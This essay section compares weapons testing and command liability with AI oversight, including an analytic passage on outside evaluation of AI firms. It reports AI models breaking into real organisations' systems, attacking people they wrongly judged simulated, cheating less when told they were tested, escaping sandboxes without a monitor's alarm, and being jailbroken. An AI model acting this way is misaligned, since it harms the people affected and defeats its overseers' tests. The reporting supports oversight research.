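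In his order, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant or beyond what the law required, and claimed it slowed the delivery of the best weapons. He projected savings of $300 million a year. That November, according to Military Times, he explained his wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is serious, because soldiers die while they wait for equipment, and a two-year trial may end by approving a drone that the enemy has already learned to defeat. But nobody can tell whether this trade is worthwhile without knowing how often the weapons fail, and the office existed to find that out. The projected savings come to about $1.1 million a year for each of the 265 programmes, which is little compared with the price of most major weapons.

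GAO found a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. That is only slightly reassuring, because fewer people are looking for such cases.

### How outsiders check AI companies

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic raised the estimate after disclosing that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It published the card on the day it started selling the model, so a company can evidently disclose bad news about a product at launch.

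Anthropic also chooses most of the tests and decides what counts as passing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company does not specify in advance what result would cross a threshold. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

Outside evaluators offer a partial remedy. Anthropic's card cites tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests models before release, but only if the developer lets it. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation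 of the company's models. It did test the next model, Mythos 5.2. An American arms manufacturer cannot similarly shut out the Pentagon's test office, although a defence secretary can leave the office too small to do the work.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. Customers cannot try them, and a company may treat them as trade secrets because their abilities would show rivals how far ahead it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models, with redactions. It argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. Outsiders therefore see less of the use that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

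In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give outsiders more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo evaluators will spend four months inside the company, studying models during training and internal use. They can publish the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should be able to learn what OpenAI did not let them examine. This arrangement looks more like the Pentagon's office than ordinary pre-release testing, but it is a short, voluntary pilot with no legal backing.

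Companies also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safety rules in general. In a trial of a prototype defence, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, and someone succeeded within a week. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but that they could still bypass every system they tested.

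The Pentagon has run its own bug bounties, and in 2016 outside hackers found 138 flaws in its public websites, but it can hardly invite strangers to attack a secret targeting system. Bounties also pay people to find flaws that an intruder can exploit, not to show that an insurer wrongly refused a claim.

Even a company with good records can overlook its own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave it real access. Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but staff found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and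 found nothing else as serious.

An outsider's request for files led to a discovery that the company's own search had missed, but only because the files existed. A company can search records of nearly everything its software did, even months later. An army can also store its system's data, but the data may not show who was inside a building that a bomb destroyed.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a rifle, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.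 The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

In the worst case, a tester can trust only the other 4%. A thousand clean tests would then count as only about 40, and the highest plausible error rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. This is probably too pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own audit linked the suspicion to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that the company does not estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it is.

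Other evidence is mixed. A researcher who writes as peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, but with stricter safeguards) from 34% to 7% of attempts, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a task that peralice chose because the model cheated on it. If tests understated the insurer's error rate as badly, the insurer would drop its check by mistake.

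Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Giving it an account of what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect accounts had opposite effects. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

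A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access to help. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's investigators later recreated the test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

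They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation isn't real. Good behaviour is less trustworthy when the model suspects a test. The incident also shows that outside evaluators can cause harm themselves. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

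Catch rates also go out of date, and a company that measured its monitor's h on last year's model would now overestimate it. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what software can reach, while an automated monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the usual safeguards for the experiment. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

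Companies have a great advantage here because people use their products every day. OpenAI can compare test results with real use and has begun to track the difference. An army at peace cannot make this comparison. If it buys a language model to recommend targets, it may not learn how misleading the tests were until it is at war.

### The enemy as a tester

The formula for clean trials works only if the trials resemble real use, and an enemy tries to make real use different. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight because it had learned to recognise walking Marines, though a human sentry would probably have heard the two laughing under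 the box.

Real enemies adapt in more damaging ways. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was 6%, because Russia had adjusted its jamming. Even a perfect initial measurement of e would have been useless by then.

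This favours keeping a person involved, who can recognise a new trick without retraining, though people fall for tricks too. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Russian drone operators reported them as real, and Russia fired at least ten expensive cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrainian officials quoted by the *Washington Post*.

Companies have opponents as well, but a fraudster who fools an insurer's software usually steals from the insurer. The loss appears in the accounts and gives the insurer a reason to re-examine the software. An enemy who fools an army's software into bombing civilians may do that army almost no harm.

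### Jamming and terminal guidance

An enemy can also make human control hard to maintain. The operator of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually steers it using live video sent over radio, and jammers near the target often break the link in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance software addresses this by letting the operator select a target while the picture is still clear. The drone then follows the target's image and steers itself for the rest of the flight.

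Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a hit is worth $100,000 to an army and letting the drone finish alone raises the chance of a hit from 15% to 75%. Keeping the operator in control to the end then costs the army an average of $60,000 a flight. This cost belongs with d in the test, although it comes from the broken link rather than lost time.

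In the invented strike, each error cost the army $60,000 in total. At that cost, keeping an operator in control to the end could at best break even, and only if every drone went for the wrong target and the operator caught every error. If the army bore the full cost of the harm, it would keep control as long as the operator prevented an error in at least 0.6% of flights. But jamming also lowers the share of errors prevented, because an operator cannot catch errors without a picture. Even an army that cared deeply about civilians might therefore let the drone finish alone when the link is bad.

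With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target and loses only the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds, for example if a child runs into view. Software that looked for another target once the original one had gone would remove more oversight. Such software becomes more attractive as jamming improves, because the operator has to hand over control earlier, when the target is further away and harder to identify.

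Armies can also get around jamming without removing the operator. Since 2024 both sides have flown drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the picture and commands without radio. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. Its wide use shows that when the radio link fails, armies will accept these drawbacks to keep a person in control if that person helps the drone hit its target.

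### Testing at the front

In July 2025, the Ukrainian accelerator Brave1 launched "Test in Ukraine", a programme that lets foreign manufacturers test their products at the front. It accepts prototypes including drones, electronic warfare systems and AI-driven products (Euronews, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). A company sends its product and provides some online training, and Ukrainian forces try the product and report back (Reuters, *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*, 2025). The manufacturer can also adjust its product on site (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*, 2025).

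Forty-five foreign companies had applied by 11 August 2025. Kohanets reported in *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* that Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said nobody in Ukraine had to wait months for a testing permit. In July 2026 Airbus (2026) announced that it would join the programme and that performance data from the front would go straight back to its developers.

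The programme is an excellent way to learn whether a drone survives Russian jamming, which no peacetime test range can fully reproduce. As Horowitz would expect, the soldiers who write the reports have a strong reason to be honest about a drone that does not work, since they may need it the next day. The programme is much less likely to reveal whom a drone hits by mistake.

### Missed targets and dead civilians

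A unit that misses its target soon finds out, because the tank drives away or the gun keeps firing, and the unit may suffer for it within minutes. The wrongful killing of a civilian is harder to detect because it looks like a successful strike on video. The body may lie behind enemy lines, where the army cannot investigate, and witnesses may have no safe way to report what happened.

On 29 August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike". Journalists visited the house and traced Ahmadi's movements that day, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake after 19 days. The admission was unusually quick, and the strike had taken place in a capital city full of reporters.

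Elsewhere, official counts miss most civilian deaths from air strikes. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2017. One in five of the strikes they attributed to the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Not all of these strikes were errors, because an army may lawfully attack a target even if it expects to kill some civilians. But if an army learned of only one in 31 of its wrong strikes, it would record a true error rate of 10% as about 0.3%.

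An army that learns mainly from visible errors will also adjust its system in a dangerous direction. Suppose that software gives the probability p that a person is an enemy fighter. A commander who considers a missed fighter and a dead civilian equally bad should attack only when p is above 50%. Now suppose that every missed fighter comes to light, but only a share v of the dead civilians does. Someone who adjusts the software to minimise known errors will attack whenever:

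p > v / (1 + v)

With v at 1/31, the threshold falls to about 3%. No army would knowingly set such a rule, and the law would forbid it. But engineers who get daily reports of missed targets and almost no reports of dead civilians will feel pressure to lower the threshold with every update.

An insurer's software can drift in a similar way, because the insurer sees every dollar it pays out while few customers appeal a refusal. But the insurer can check for errors, since it has the name and address of everyone it has refused and can hire someone to review 500 refusals chosen at random. An army may have to wait until it controls the ground to learn its own error rate, and by then it will probably have moved on to other targets.

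### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy can help preserve a human check. In the race models described earlier, competitors took fewer risks when they could not see each other's strength. A company that does not know a rival's unreleased model is far ahead feels less pressure to shorten its safety tests, and an army that does not know how fast an enemy approves strikes has no specific speed to match.

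Secrecy slows a race only if rivals underestimate what is hidden. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, and many Americans feared that it was well ahead. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful, but by then the United States was already building hundreds. Soviet secrecy had sped up the race by hiding a weakness. Military planners who prepare for the worst are especially likely to overestimate a rival in this way. Companies may do so less often, since they can at least try the products their competitors sell.

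An army also has a good reason to hide certain faults, because an enemy who learns which signal makes a drone lose its way will transmit that signal. This does not justify hiding faults from an inspector with a security clearance, or hiding how often analysts mistake a family for a group of fighters. When nobody independent can examine errors, secrecy mainly protects the people who made them, and the state secrets privilege can also keep the evidence out of court.

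For decades the Pentagon's test office handled this fairly well by keeping sensitive details classified and publishing annual reports on how weapons performed. By the end of July 2026, all of these reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protest by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who sit on the committees that oversee the armed forces. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any report it classifies or restricts, and the two lawmakers argue that Congress always intended the public to see one.

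Removing the old reports hides little from a foreign intelligence service, which could have downloaded them years ago. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has also put copies online. The main loss will be the public record of weapons that enter service from now on, including those that use AI, because nobody can archive reports that the office doesn't publish.

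## Command responsibility and the duties of company officers

An officer who fears punishment may insist on a careful human check even when nobody outside the army can see how often its weapons kill the wrong people. In the invented strike, the army keeps the check if the officer's expected personal penalty, S, is at least $3,250 per strike. Because the check prevents an error in only 3% of strikes, that is about $108,000 per error prevented. If a ruined career costs an officer $1 million in pay, pension and reputation, a wrong strike would have to carry about an 11% chance of ruining the officer's career.

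### What a commander answers for

In 1945 a US military commission tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japan's army in the Philippines. Japanese troops had killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila, while Yamashita was in the mountains of northern Luzon with poor communications. The prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings. The commission sentenced him to death, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946. Lawyers still dispute whether the commission found that he knew about the crimes or condemned him merely for holding the post.

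Later courts asked for more proof of personal fault. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander guilty of crimes by others on these conditions:

- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia understood this as the real ability to prevent or punish them, so a title is neither necessary nor sufficient.
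- The commander knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. An officer who avoids reading the reports can therefore be guilty.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them to authorities who could prosecute.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The knowledge condition is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The doctrine can cover company managers too. In 2000 the tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly for crimes his employees committed during the genocide. But the doctrine hardly matters in ordinary business, because harms such as an insurer wrongly refusing claims are not war crimes.

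The International Criminal Court's reach over armies is also limited. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. Ukraine joined in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

### When the error is a machine's

Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers. The drone is not a subordinate in the usual sense, since nobody can court-martial it. A judge might overlook that, because a commander often has more control over a drone than over a distant platoon. The greater obstacle to command responsibility is that there may be no crime the commander failed to prevent, because war crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, and software has neither.

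Adding a human check does not close this gap, because an analyst who looks at the drone's picture and honestly mistakes the bus for a troop carrier has not committed a war crime either.

A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians may still be directly guilty of an indiscriminate attack. No court has settled what error rate would make using such a weapon reckless, so one wrong target in ten might or might not be enough. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which includes carrying out a duty negligently, even if no war crime occurs. An officer who lets reviewers approve targets without looking at them is more likely to face this charge than a war crimes charge, although the penalties are much lighter.

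Officers may also hold themselves responsible when no court would. After his platoon fired on the wrong position in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, although nobody had committed a crime. That attitude could strengthen a human check more than any statute, but Ramos knew the two men who were wounded, while an officer in another country who approves strikes from a list may never learn the names of the dead.

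### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons creates duties but no crimes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity when it rewrote the 2012 version. Some flexibility is defensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgement than a drone that targets people. But a vague standard is hard to enforce against an officer who sets the level too low.

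A new autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of purchasing for the second. In the second review, the officials must verify that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, that tests have covered what an enemy might do, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also be designed to stop, or ask an operator for further input, if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A substantial change to the algorithms or the targets requires a new review.

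The directive requires much less than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version does neither. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review, and neither do "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

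Under the directive, a Ukrainian-style drone that follows a chosen tank despite jamming would count as semi-autonomous. A drone sent to find any tank of a certain model would not, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target.

Decision-support software largely falls outside the review because it is not a weapon. A program can propose a hundred targets a day, and the missiles that hit them count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target. The directive sets no minimum time for that selection, so it does little about the danger that worries Horowitz most, even though his office oversaw the rewriting.

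The directive also allows the trade-off in the test. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised this waiver and the lack of transparency about the process.

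An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 text "a clarification, not a major change". That version was still current in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating its definitions. It does not appear to have been revised since.

The directive sets no punishment of its own, so its effect on S is indirect. It requires named officials to approve a weapon and the services to certify that its operators are properly trained. If the weapon later kills the wrong people, investigators know whom to question, but they have nobody comparable to question about a target list that never went through the review.

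### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would write much of this policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains it better. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

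These records could raise S more than the general language about responsibility. A prosecutor or investigating officer must show what a commander should have known, and a file of earlier near misses is good evidence of that. But officers may report fewer near misses if the reports can ruin them. American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by collecting safety reports through NASA and sparing pilots some penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The repository would probably need a similar arrangement.

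The committee took most of its language from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted the text. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It also assigns important testing duties to the Pentagon office that has lost much of its staff.

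The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill would order the department to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed". Senate Bill 4784 would at least require an assessment of AI's effect on soldiers' skills, which bears on whether they could still take over from a failing machine.

The bill then stalled over a different dispute. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating it, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). According to Legis1, Democrats were protesting against President Trump's continuing a war without authorisation from Congress. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate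 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such rules. Congress usually finishes its annual defence bill in December after negotiations between the two chambers, so at the start of that month the committee's provisions could still be changed or dropped.

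### What directors and executives answer for

Company directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, not to the people its products injure. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a court in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors break this duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Carelessness is not enough, and the *Caremark* judge thought that few claims against directors would be harder to win.

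Shareholders who sue directors over safety failures do better when safety is central to the business. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from the American manufacturer Blue Bell. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors proceed because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. But in 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders could not show that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law. The directors of an AI company could use the same defence wherever no law requires a human check. A law that did require one could therefore expose directors to shareholder lawsuits even if it set no personal penalty.

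A harsher rule comes from *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when government inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park knew of the problem and had left it to his subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. Prosecutors using this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine need not prove intent or even knowledge, though an executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

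*Park* fits a machine's error much better than command responsibility does, because rats had contaminated the food and prosecutors did not have to show that any warehouse worker had committed a crime. But the doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs, medical devices and some environmental offences. It could cover the head of a company that sells defective diagnostic software, but not an executive whose coding agent deletes a stranger's files. Punishments are also usually light. Park paid $250. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison in 2015 after their company's eggs had made thousands of people ill.

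Securities law punishes people who mislead investors. An executive who tells investors that a person approves every decision, when the reviewers only click "yes", may be committing fraud, but openly abolishing the check is not fraud. In 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud over the opposite claim. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed the purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

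Britain has gone further in banking, where each senior manager must answer for a defined part of the business. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly. He had not intended any harm, and no employee had committed a crime. Under a similar rule for AI, the manager who allocates reviewers' time would have a personal reason to do it carefully.

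| Rule | Who answers | What must have gone wrong | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Commander or other superior | A subordinate committed an international crime | Knew or should have known; stricter for civilians |
| Dereliction of duty | Member of the US armed forces | The person neglected a duty | Negligence is enough |
| *Caremark* | Company director or officer | The company suffered a loss after a failure of monitoring | Bad faith |
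| *Park* | Executive with authority over the problem | The company broke certain public-health laws | None, beyond failing to use that authority |
| Securities fraud | Anyone who misleads investors | A false or misleading statement | Intent or recklessness, in most cases |

### Punishment in practice

Commanders face the most severe penalties in law, but courts rarely impose them. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic, where its members murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 he became the first person the International Criminal Court convicted on the basis of command responsibility, and the court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial court had misjudged what he could reasonably have done about troops in another country. He had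 already spent ten years in custody, which would frighten most commanders even if they were eventually acquitted.

The appeal judges also held that a commander may consider how a measure would affect military operations and choose the least disruptive one, provided it can reasonably be expected to work. This rule is sensible for a general with limited staff, but it also makes delay cost, d, part of the definition of a commander's duty. A commander whose human check was quick and poor could argue that a slower one would have disrupted operations.

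In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz while its crew was looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The gunship's targeting sensors had first pointed at an empty field, and the crew then mistakenly picked out the hospital from a verbal description. The crew sent the coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but did so only about a minute before firing. That left far too little time for a human check, and nobody at the headquarters made the connection.

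The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, through measures such as removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who announced the results, said that people usually reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. The response was still unusually strong, since nobody was punished for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, and the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his time in command.

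Officers face a greater risk of punishment when their own people die. Collisions involving two American destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, killed 17 sailors in 2017. The Navy dismissed both captains and the admiral in charge of the fleet. The *McCain*'s captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors to use the ship's new touchscreen controls. The *McCain*'s crew had lost track of which station was steering, and investigators blamed poor training and a confusing design. The Navy later decided to replace its touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones.

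Suppose that only one in 31 wrong strikes on civilians is discovered, and that one in ten of those discovered ruins an officer's career. If a ruined career costs the officer $1 million, S is about $97 per strike, far below the $3,250 needed to keep the check. If the errors killed friendly troops instead, all of them would be discovered. With a 50% chance that each one ruined a career, S would be $15,000, and the check would be kept.

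Companies punish and protect different people. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off during automated driving, and some months earlier had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

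A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. But they also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails.

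After the two Boeing crashes, prosecutors charged one individual, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. Shareholders brought a *Caremark* claim against the directors, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, faced his clearest personal penalty under securities law, agreeing to pay $1 million over allegations that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Insurance cannot cover a military officer's reprimand as it covered the directors' settlement.

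Personal liability is least effective against many small errors. When only 0.2% of the hypothetical insurer's customers appeal, the check costs $20 a claim but is worth only $1.20. S would have to be $18.80 a claim to cover the difference. On a million claims a year, managers would have to expect $18.8 million in personal penalties, far more than any existing rule would impose.

### The moral crumple zone

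Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had trusted the light.

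The personal penalty can produce this result even when everybody behaves rationally. Let V be what punishment would cost the commander. Let p₀ be the chance of punishment after an error if there was no human check, and p₁ the chance if there was a check but it missed the error. Then:

S = V × e × [p₀ − (1 − h) × p₁]

If the commander is equally likely to face punishment in both situations, S rises with the catch rate, h. At the 11% chance worked out earlier, a check that catches 30% of errors gives an S of $3,250, and one that catches 60% gives $6,500. The commander therefore has a personal reason to give reviewers more time and better information.

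If the mere presence of a reviewer protects the commander completely, so that p₁ is zero, a 3.25% chance of punishment without a check is enough to make S $3,250. S stays the same whether the reviewer catches every error or none. The commander therefore gains as much from a cheaper reviewer, such as a tired corporal with twenty seconds, as from an expert with an hour.

If liability ends once someone has signed, the sign-off will survive but may not provide real oversight. The commander should have to show that the reviewer had enough time, information and authority to refuse. Article 28 already requires "necessary and reasonable" measures, and a court could find that a hurried signature falls short of that standard. In company law, *Park* comes closer to this approach, because an executive does not escape liability simply by delegating the problem.

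Punishing the reviewer as well can help if the reviewer is able to do better. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid than those who did not. But they could check the aid's advice against other instruments. A reviewer who sees only the machine's recommendation and a blurred photograph has no comparable way to check the recommendation, even under threat of punishment.

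### Telling the two effects apart

A record of who approved each strike doesn't show whether a commander insists on control or wants somebody to blame, since either kind of commander would keep the reviewer in place. The best evidence would be the share of errors planted by testers that reviewers catch before and after personal liability increases. If liability improves oversight, that share should rise. If liability only makes reviewers take the blame, they will keep signing approvals, but the share will stay flat or even fall as the number of decisions grows.

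Staffing records would help too. A commander who expects to answer for bad reviews should limit how many targets each reviewer handles and accept some delay, while one who expects the reviewer to take the blame has no reason to. Records of refusals would also help, especially if they show whether reviewers who reject many targets are later promoted or moved to another job. After an accident, investigators should ask whether the people punished had any say over staffing, design or the pace of work.

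The known cases do not settle the matter. Uber put two people in each test car and switched the factory emergency braking back on when it resumed testing in December 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Vasquez until almost two years later, so public pressure and the threat to the business explain these changes better than fear of prison does. The Navy adopted mechanical throttles after both punishments and an embarrassing investigation, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

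An army could use an exercise to test where liability works best. It could tell half of its commanders that they would be held responsible for every planted error their reviewers missed, and tell the other half that only the reviewers would be held responsible. Each commander would then decide how many reviewers to assign and how long to give them, and would lose points for delay. If the first group allowed more time and its reviewers caught more errors, that would be good evidence that liability works best when it falls on the person who controls the conditions of the review. An insurer could run the same trial on old claims, which would take a few weeks of staff time.

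## What firms and armed forces have done under pressure

Nobody appears to have run either trial, so the best evidence is what organisations have done under pressure from a rival or an enemy. The four questions for each case are whether the organisation changed its written rule, whether reviewers got less time for each decision, whether they could still stop the action, and whether the organisation gave competition as its reason.

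If the earlier estimates are roughly right, companies would probably drop human checks mainly where each error is small or its victims stay silent. Armies would probably drop them where the victims are foreign civilians or where a delay could lose the fight. Both would probably keep a check whose failure would ruin them. However, the error rate in the hypothetical strike came from Gaza, so a good match with events there would be only weak evidence for the estimates.

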